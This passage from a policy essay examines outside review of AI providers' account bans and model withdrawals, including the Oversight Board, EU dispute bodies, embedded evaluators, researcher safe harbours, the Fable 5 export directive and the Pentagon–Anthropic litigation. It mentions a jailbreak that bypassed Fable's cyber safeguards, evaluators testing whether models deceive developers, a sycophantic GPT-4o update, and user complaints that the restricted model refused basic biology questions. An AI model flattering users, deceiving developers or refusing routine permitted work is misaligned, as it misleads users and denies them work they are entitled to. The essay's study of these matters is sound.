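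In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and another member, Ronaldo Lemos, urge AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Decisions would then create precedents, and outsiders could criticise them. They accept that Anthropic has done more than many of its peers, and mention its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. The Trust may influence how Anthropic behaves in general, but banned users can't take complaints to it.

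The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, gives users no rights or safeguards. That is true, but the document is mainly addressed to the model. A right to be told the reasons for a ban would do more good in the terms of service, where a court could enforce it.

For now, the Board can only advise these companies. It has taken steps towards working with other firms, but Meta has so far declined to go ahead, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. The Board has still studied models made by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they refused requests about repressive governments more than twice as often as similar requests about more democratic ones, as summarised in MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship,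 Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). Anyone with an account can run such tests, but outsiders cannot study a company's bans this way because the evidence is in its internal files.

### Europe's dispute bodies

The EU's certified dispute bodies are open to any user of a platform and do not depend on a single company for funding. One of the best known, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta funded. Platforms pay most of the running costs through fees for each case.

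These bodies often disagree with the platforms. According to the European Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, gives an overturn rate of 65 per cent for disputes over posts that platforms had removed under their rules on restricted goods and services. A company's own reviewers had usually already rejected these complaints, so the figures suggest that internal appeals miss many mistakes, although, like Anthropic's reversal figures, they are not error rates for all decisions.

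The Centre has much more trouble reviewing bans. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content the Centre needs to review the decision independently. The Centre can then rule for the user by default, but a default ruling doesn't establish whether the ban was right, and the platform is free to ignore it. The share of all cases in which platforms send the content has also stopped rising.

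An AI provider might be even more reluctant to send its files, because a dispute over a chatbot ban may involve months of private conversations and a secret detection signal, whereas the public could usually read a disputed post. The user can agree to share the conversations, and the provider could let the reviewer inspect the evidence about the signal on the provider's premises, under a duty of confidence.

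All the figures above come from social media. A dispute body can hear a complaint about ChatGPT or Claude only if the relevant part of the service is an online platform under the DSA and the body is certified for that type of dispute. Whether private chats qualify is unsettled. A developer whose custom chatbot OpenAI removed from its public store would probably make the best test case. Even if she won, she might regain only the store listing, not her API key.

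### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see information that a dispute body is unlikely to see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

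OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements concern the models' risks and how the companies manage them. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce and Goodfire for studying what happens inside a model. Neither company has announced that an evaluator will review bans, and a banned customer cannot bring a case to the evaluators. The comparison with bank examiners also slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish what it finds.

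The evaluators could still come across useful evidence. Detecting misuse is one way a provider controls the risk from its models, so an evaluator might test how many dangerous users the detection system misses. The records used in that test would also help show how many innocent users the system catches. METR could perhaps answer both questions with one sample of accounts, if its agreement allowed this and its staff thought the second question worth the time.

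Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that such evaluators are as independent as they appear. He describes a small group of organisations that share staff, donors and a background in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on extinction risks from AI. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, so two of OpenAI's four assessors have a personal link. The chief executive of another such group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

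Ties like these don't show that anyone has softened a report, and in a young field most experts will have worked together. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Bak-Coleman's point is stronger when applied to the choice of what to examine. People who entered the field to prevent catastrophes may look hard for a model that could help build a weapon, but never think to ask about a chemistry student who lost her account.

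Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, found a similar separation among four open letters on AI oversight from the second half of 2026. One, from a network of evaluation groups called the AI Evaluator Forum, set out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators and had more than 200 signatures. Another, from 84 academics, technical experts and civil society groups, mostly outside the rich countries, called for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance. Pielemeier was not a neutral judge, because his own organisation helped to run the project behind that second letter. He noticed that all four letters called for independent oversight, but relatively few people had signed more than one. The human rights groups have more experience of complaints from users, while the evaluators are the ones with access to the companies.

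### A safe harbour for researchers

Embedded evaluators need the company's invitation, but many other researchers test models through ordinary accounts. This often requires breaking the usage policy, for example by asking a chatbot how to make a poison.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argued that the threat of losing an account was discouraging this work. Midjourney had repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. Whatever its reasons for the bans, the company had an obvious interest in stopping him. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposed safe harbor.

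The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts. It could do this by having a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet researchers before they begin, or by having somebody independent review a suspension afterwards. Both methods address the main weakness Longpre and colleagues saw in existing policies, which was that some companies kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

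Criminals could also claim to be researchers. Vetting in advance would stop most of them, but it favours people with a university post and could exclude a skilled amateur or a journalist on a deadline. Review after a suspension is open to more people, but it takes longer and may come too late for a study that depends on repeating the same tests on the same model. A company could reasonably offer both, and keep the power to immediately suspend a researcher who finds something dangerous and starts to use it.

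Companies have adopted more of the legal part of the proposal than of the technical part. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Anthropic's programmes for sensitive security and biology work also help some researchers, but Anthropic decides who gets in, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted someone else to decide.

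The published appeal procedures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer suspended researchers a reviewer from outside the company. The security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" got the account back only because OpenAI reversed its decision, and would have had nobody else to appeal to if it hadn't.

### What individual appeals miss

Even a fast and independent appeals body would reach very few banned users. If it reviewed 1,800 AI cases in six months, as many as the European bodies reviewed from three social networks, it would cover roughly one in 220 of the appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026. It could add staff, but the legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks individual appeals are the wrong place to look for errors.

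In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek criticised what she called the standard picture of moderation, in which a company applies rules to one post after another and corrects its mistakes on appeal, much like a court. She argued that the most important decisions come earlier, when a company chooses what its software looks for, how much certainty it requires before the software acts, and how many people check the results. Each choice determines the outcome of thousands of cases, and an appeal in one case doesn't change the choice.

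Appeals also give a distorted view of a company's errors. People who appeal are not typical of those the company treated wrongly, and nobody appeals because a company failed to ban a scammer. Reviewers who see only appeals may therefore push the company to ban less, even where it already misses too many offenders. Douek also worried that a visible appeals process could make a company look accountable while its most important choices escaped scrutiny. She wanted regulators to look at the whole system. Companies would, for example, separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who handle growth or government relations, and regularly publish plans and reports on how they moderate.

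Her criticism applies even more strongly to AI account bans than to post removals. Other people may have seen a post before it was removed, and users can compare what the platform removed with what it left up. Banned chatbot users can see only their own case, so they can't know whether 5,000 other people lost access over the same faulty signal.

The usual reply is that individual cases show auditors where to look. Meta's contradictory pages about strikes were already public, but the Board compared them and published the result only when it considered a case about one ban. The Appeals Centre writes that its disputes are beginning to reveal patterns in how platforms misapply their policies. A case also includes the user's explanation, which aggregate figures leave out. If six banned users independently explain that they teach chemistry, an auditor has a good idea of what to test next. Douek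 herself saw value in examining complaints in groups.

In a hypothetical case, a faulty signal causes 20,000 wrongful bans, and 700 of those users appeal. An outside body reviews ten of the cases and restores all ten accounts. If the review ends there, the other 19,990 users stay banned unless the company's own staff restore some of their accounts, and Douek is right. But if the reviewer can see that all ten bans relied on the same signal, the company can find every account the signal affected and check them together. The Oversight Board already has a limited form of this power. When it rules on a post, Meta must consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context.

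Individual cases cannot show how common an error is, so measuring that takes a random audit. The two methods complement each other, because an audit of 1,000 random bans could easily miss a fault that affects only Armenian users or toxicology students, while a handful of complaints might expose it within a week. The Oversight Board appears to accept that it needs both. When Meta moved towards more advanced AI in its moderation, the Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* called for more data, published assessments and independent oversight of the change. An article in Just Security goes further and proposes several layers of outside scrutiny by oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and user councils.

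More reviewers will help only if they can see the evidence. A dispute body that receives the user's letter but not the flagged conversation cannot tell whether the ban was a mistake, let alone whether the same mistake affected anyone else. To make outside review work, an AI provider could start by promising to give the reviewer the case file whenever the user agrees, including the detection signal, which only the reviewer would see.

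## Withdrawal of whole models and cutoffs ordered by governments

A provider that withdraws a whole model accuses nobody, so a reviewer has no accusation to check against a user's file, as they would after a ban. Everyone loses the model at the same time, whether they used it to study chemistry or to plan a poisoning, and nothing they could say about their own conduct would change the decision. A withdrawal can still be arbitrary, especially if a government orders it without giving reasons, but individual hearings are the wrong protection against that.

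### Who should get a hearing

The US Supreme Court drew a similar line more than a century ago in two Denver property disputes. The city had charged landowners for paving a street, and in *Londoner v. Denver* (1908) the Court held that they had a right to argue against the charges on their own land. Colorado later raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court refused one owner a hearing on the increase. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in it and must rely on their power over those who make it.

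A provider's customers do not elect its directors, so they have less of that power than Denver's taxpayers had. They can complain in public, enforce their contracts or leave. They mostly need advance notice, a public explanation and a substitute model that works with their software. A firm that has built a product around one model will gain more from eight weeks to test another than from a chance to argue its case.

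When a government orders the withdrawal, the provider is like the landowner on the paved street, because the order names the company and rests on facts about its product that its engineers may understand better than the officials do. The provider's customers are still like everyone else in Denver, and they depend on the provider to argue for them.

### Planned and emergency withdrawals

Providers retire old models routinely, partly because the same chips can run newer ones. Anthropic promises in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promises the same for models in general release on its cloud. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date, so customers have to switch their software to another model and check that their product still works. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its released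 models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle bring one back.

Users of chat apps have had less warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it to paying subscribers after an outcry. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

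An emergency withdrawal cannot wait 60 days, or even 15. In April 2025 OpenAI began to roll back an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Few people lost anything, since the previous version took its place. The harm from an emergency withdrawal depends heavily on whether the provider has a good substitute ready. Even if the provider could not warn anyone beforehand, it can explain the withdrawal on the day it happens.

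### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. It released the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted, to a smaller group as Claude Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Amazon researchers then used Fable to obtain information on how to conduct a cyberattack, and their finding led the US government to act.

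On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Export rules can apply to people inside the country because they treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as a "deemed export". A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

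Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day. It did not try to sort customers by nationality, which would have been hard to do within hours because it knew many of its users only by an email address and a payment card. An American firm with no foreign staff therefore lost Fable, even though the order was not about Americans. Anthropic has since begun to check some users' passports, so it might be able to comply more narrowly next time, though the complaints from Russian and Chinese passport holders suggest how that could go wrong.

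The government cited national security, specifically a possible jailbreak that would bypass the safeguards limiting Fable's use for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and argued that any sufficiently capable model, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, could find the same vulnerability and produce an attack. It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

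If Anthropic was right about Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, the directive took little away from attackers. The government could answer that a stronger model is more dangerous even when a weaker one can do the same task, because the stronger one may succeed more often and with less help. A written technical finding would have made it much easier to judge between these two arguments.

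Weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company citing "significant progress". Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the method Amazon's researchers had found. Fable returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

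Fable came back more restricted. Anthropic now blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, and it admitted that this would also happen to some routine coding tasks. Users also complained that the model refused basic questions in biology. These limits were visible, unlike the covert ones in the original release. But the customers subject to the new safeguards had taken no part in the talks that produced them, and both negotiating parties had good reason to accept some extra false positives in return for a deal.

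The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some business software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have moved onto Fable on 9 June without choosing to and lost it three days later. It advised clients to find every internal tool that might call the models, disable or reroute it, and record when access had stopped.

### Anthropic's standard for governments and for itself

Anthropic called for the government to use a process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. DeepLearning.AI asked for something similar and added that the process should be predictable, so that companies know in advance what standard they have to meet. (Its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses.)

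Anthropic objected to acting on a security concern without detailed written support, and the people it bans could ask the same of it. Its notice to Belo, the Argentine firm it wrongly suspended in April, referred only to "a high volume of signals". Anthropic could argue to the government that its flaw was no worse than those in other models, but Belo could not dispute signals that nobody had described to it. Anthropic also negotiated with senior officials, while its banned users have only an appeal form.

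The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. The government can fine or prosecute a company that disobeys, and the Constitution limits how it uses that power, whereas a banned user usually loses only one supplier. A company that bans millions of accounts also cannot spend weeks negotiating over each one. But Anthropic's reason for wanting the evidence applies at any scale, and a notice that named the rule and the conduct would meet much of the standard.

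Anthropic came closer to meeting its own standard in the withdrawal than it does in many bans. On the same day, it announced that the government had ordered the suspension, named the affected models and told customers which other models they could still use.

### The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's veto

Four months before the Fable directive, the US government had cut its own staff off from Anthropic's models. The contract dispute behind this began in the autumn of 2025, when the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

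On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and other agencies followed within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model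 for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The officials and contractors who lost Claude had broken no rule and had no more say in the decision than Anthropic's customers would have in June.

Hegseth said he feared a supplier that could overrule its customer. He told Anthropic that other companies "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and in his post he accused Anthropic of trying to seize veto power over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle.

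The provider of a hosted model has this power over an ordinary subscriber, but Anthropic did not have it over the Pentagon. According to Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, it hands over a finished model, which then runs on systems the company cannot reach. It cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the military asks it. To change anything, it has to train a new version, which the Department tests and can decline to install. The usage policy was a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

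By the summer the government had stopped relying on the risk of a mid-battle shutdown and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether Anthropic could be trusted.

A veto can also be contractual, though. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. An officer who obeys the contract would then need a private firm's permission in the middle of an operation, even if the software would work without it. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the related case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. His concern is a good reason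 to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help the Department do, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur.

### The ruling on notice and a hearing

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions (a user reposted the decision online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). She found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice or opportunity to respond. On 27 August she confirmed this in a final judgment and also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

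Judge Lin applied the *Mathews* factors. To bring a due process claim, Anthropic had to show that the government had taken away something the Constitution protects. A damaged reputation is not enough by itself, but it counts if it comes with the loss of a legal right. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court applied this idea to a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol. The government had likewise officially labeled Anthropic an adversary, and the company had lost its right to compete for government work.

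She found a serious risk of error because the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works. The company could easily have corrected that misunderstanding, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued.

The government argued that it could hear Anthropic's objections after acting. Judge Lin accepted that an emergency can justify this, as when officials freeze the assets of a suspected terrorist group before the money disappears. But the Pentagon controlled when it installed any new version of Claude, so nothing required it to act at once. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also pointed out that the law lets it keep some information secret, but it had filed its entire record in this case on a public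 docket.

She required only a modest hearing. Unless there is a real emergency, the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and accept at least a written reply before it decides. She took this procedure from earlier rulings, one of them only nine days old, in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had applied it to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. An AI provider could offer its larger business customers the same procedure at little cost.

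The judgment also bears on who should decide. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who represented the Pentagon in the contract talks. His memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result and called it final. Judge Lin held that this broke the Department's regulations, and that Hegseth had also not properly considered less drastic measures, as the statute required him to do.

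Judge Lin set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means. A company that wins only on procedure may get less. In Hesai's case, the appeals court found only procedural errors, so it sent the decision back to the Pentagon and left the label in place in the meantime. Anthropic got more because Judge Lin also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

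### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to exclusions under it. Anthropic asked that court to suspend the exclusion during the case, and on 8 April the court refused (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. They added that a hearing before the exclusion would be valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts.

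That last point undervalues hearings, because a hearing can also correct factual errors, and Anthropic had some to correct. The three judges seem to have recognised this, since in the same order they told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery.

On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the opinion. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He found it sufficient that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, because the Department could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". The lack of a remote off switch therefore did not help the company. The court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the statute in her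 case, which has a narrower definition.

The majority also held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic before hearing from it because of the need to move quickly. Anthropic had argued that the claim of urgency was improper. The court answered that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic could not show that challenging the exclusion earlier would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's reply on 3 June.

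This reasoning could make a right to prior notice very hard to enforce. An official who skips the notice can cure the error by rejecting the company's arguments later, after he has committed himself in public. Judge Lin took the better view, that a court cannot presume an earlier reply would have made no difference. The urgency is also doubtful, because the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

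Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read it as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A provider in that position might drop a restriction from its usage policy under pressure, without explaining the change to its other customers. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of uncertainty for every technology company that sells to the military.

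As a result, the designation that Judge Lin reviewed is void, but the exclusion under the 2018 law still bars Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and from Pentagon contractors' work for the Department. On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped a notice Congress required. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive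 since 2018. The government had appealed against the March injunction in California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The European Commission's procedure

The European Union's *AI Act* sets out in advance how a model can be removed from the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

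Before it makes such a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar settlement in June, but only after the model was no longer available.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights set out in an EU regulation on product safety. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it. Before it decides, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the provider as soon as possible after deciding and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

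| | Fable directive, June 2026 | Pentagon exclusion, March 2026 | Withdrawal under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to the provider | No detailed written support, according to Anthropic | Supporting material 16 days after the decision | Exact grounds, with the decision |
| Chance to answer | Negotiations afterwards | Written reply afterwards | Ten working days beforehand, except in urgent cases |
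| Court review | Limited by export law | D.C. Circuit only | EU courts |
| Hearing for the model's users | None | None | None |

Under the European timetable, a withdrawal proposed on 12 June could not have taken effect before about 26 June unless the Commission declared it urgent. The Commission probably would have done so, since a working method of attack is a clear emergency. Even then, Anthropic would have had a right to written reasons and a prompt review. American export law offers much less protection, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still raise constitutional claims.

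The European procedure also has weaknesses. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission makes the first judgment about urgency. Only the provider has a right to respond. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission that its provider has broken the Act, but they have no right to object when the Commission proposes to withdraw the model.

### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Customers who cannot challenge an order themselves may want a supplier that has promised to do so. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would "promptly and vigorously" contest, in court if necessary, any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the Commission, store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and arrange for European partners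 to keep services running if it had to stop.

The pledge was a response to fears of American sanctions. A few weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the US had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

A provider that promises to contest an order may still comply with it, so the service can stay off throughout the case unless a judge suspends the order at the start. Such a suspension can be hard to win when a government invokes national security, as Anthropic's failure to get one in April shows. The pledge also concerns cloud operations in general, so the removal of a single model might not trigger it. The arrangement with European partners could protect customers better, since it does not depend on winning in court. To keep a model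 like Claude running, however, the partners would need its weights, which belong to Anthropic, as well as Microsoft's code.

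## The effect of procedural safeguards on speed and safety

An AI company's safety team could admit that some of its bans are unfair and still oppose warnings, appeals and outside review, because each might give an attacker more time. If they do, treating users more fairly would increase the risk to the people those users might harm.

### The objection from safety

A hacker who learns that a provider is about to close their account can finish the malware, copy the stolen files and open another account before the deadline. Appeals take up staff time that could go to finding the next attack, and a gang with a hundred accounts can have a chatbot write a hundred appeals. A few of these will succeed and restore access to attackers the company had already cut off. If an outsider has to approve a shutdown, they might be unavailable or unconvinced while a model helps somebody attack a hospital. Failing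 to stop a poisoning is also a worse mistake than wrongly closing a student's chat account for a week, because the poisoning can't be reversed.

A procedure that ignored the harm a delayed cutoff could allow would be reckless, but only safeguards that come before a cutoff can delay it. OpenAI, for instance, hears appeals only after a ban, so its appeals don't delay the ban.

Advance notice is the safeguard most likely to help an attacker, and regulators sometimes withhold it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. According to its *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC prepares suspensions in secret to protect its investigations, and to protect the company if the SEC decides not to act. A business that uses an AI model might want the same secrecy, since a rumour of an investigation could drive away its customers. Once a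 suspension starts, the SEC publishes the company's name. Notice at that point gives an attacker no extra time, and the danger of tipping off a suspect rarely justifies delaying an explanation.

### When to act before reviewing

A simple model helps to show when a provider should cut off access first and when it should check first. (This is an illustration with invented figures.) Suppose that software flags an account and a person needs *T* days to review it. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *h* the daily harm from a real abuser who stays active, and *c* the daily cost to an innocent user who loses access. If the provider waits for the review, the expected loss is *p* × *h* × *T*. If it acts first, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *T*. Because *T* is on both sides, it cancels out, and acting first is better when

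*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The table uses a 90 per cent chance that the flag is right and a cost of 200 dollars a day to an innocent user.

| | Mild abuse, *h* = 10 dollars | Severe abuse, *h* = 50,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day from waiting | 9 dollars | 45,000 dollars |
| Expected loss per day from acting first | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Better choice | Review first | Act first |
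| Loss from the better choice, one-day review | 9 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Loss from the better choice, ten-day review | 90 dollars | 200 dollars |

The length of a review doesn't affect whether the provider should cut off access before the review or wait for its result, but a ten-day review does ten times as much harm as a one-day review in either case. A faster review helps innocent users if the provider cuts off access first, and the abuser's victims if it waits. Hiring more reviewers therefore improves both fairness and safety.

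American judges reason in much the same way when they decide whether to impose a temporary order before a trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a maker of surgical staplers had abruptly cut off its distributor. Posner (1986) wrote that a judge should grant the order if *P* × *H*p is greater than (1 − *P*) × *H*d, where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H*p is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*d is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. He offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard, and accepted that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms.

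He counted only irreparable harm, meaning harm that later damages would not make good, and he let judges count harm to third parties on either side. If a suspension stops a firm's AI product from working, *c* should therefore include its customers' losses. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out compensation for a suspension, so a wrongly suspended firm may never recover its own losses. The case for checking before a suspension is stronger when the provider offers less compensation for its mistakes.

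In this model, *h* should include only the harm that a cutoff would prevent. The Tumbler Ridge killer opened a second ChatGPT account after the first was banned, so the ban prevented much less harm than it might have. If half of all banned abusers return within hours, *h* should be roughly half the harm that abusers do.

When *h* is large, even very weak evidence can justify acting first. If *h* is 50,000 dollars and *c* is 200, acting first is better whenever the flag has more than a 0.4 per cent chance of being right. The provider should then suspend 100 accounts even if 99 of the owners are innocent. Suspending them may be acceptable for a few hours, but banning them permanently would be appalling. This reasoning also gives the provider an easy excuse, because the provider estimates *h* and can call almost anything a severe danger. Publishing a list of the violations that lead to immediate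 suspension would make that excuse harder to use.

Losses can also come all at once. Suppose an innocent firm would lose 50,000 dollars the moment its product stopped and 200 dollars a day after that, while a real abuser would do 1,000 dollars of harm a day. With *p* still at 0.9, waiting costs 900 dollars a day, and acting first costs 5,000 dollars plus 20 dollars a day. Waiting is better only if the review takes less than about six days. Quick reviews therefore make it practical for a provider to question more businesses before cutting them off.

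### What appeals cost

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took five minutes and a reviewer worked 900 hours in the half-year, the company would need about 37 reviewers. At half an hour per appeal, it would need about 220. That is a real expense, but the company had deployed one model to "hundreds of millions of people", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The reviewers also don't have to be the people who track hackers.

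Mistakes often come in batches, which reduces the work of reviewing appeals. On 25 June 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) that it had wrongly cancelled a batch of subscriptions, which took about ten hours to fix. After a mass suspension that summer, a support reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* told a user whose account had not been restored with the others that it probably needed an individual review. If a provider sorts appeals by the signal that caused each ban, one good decision can settle thousands of appeals.

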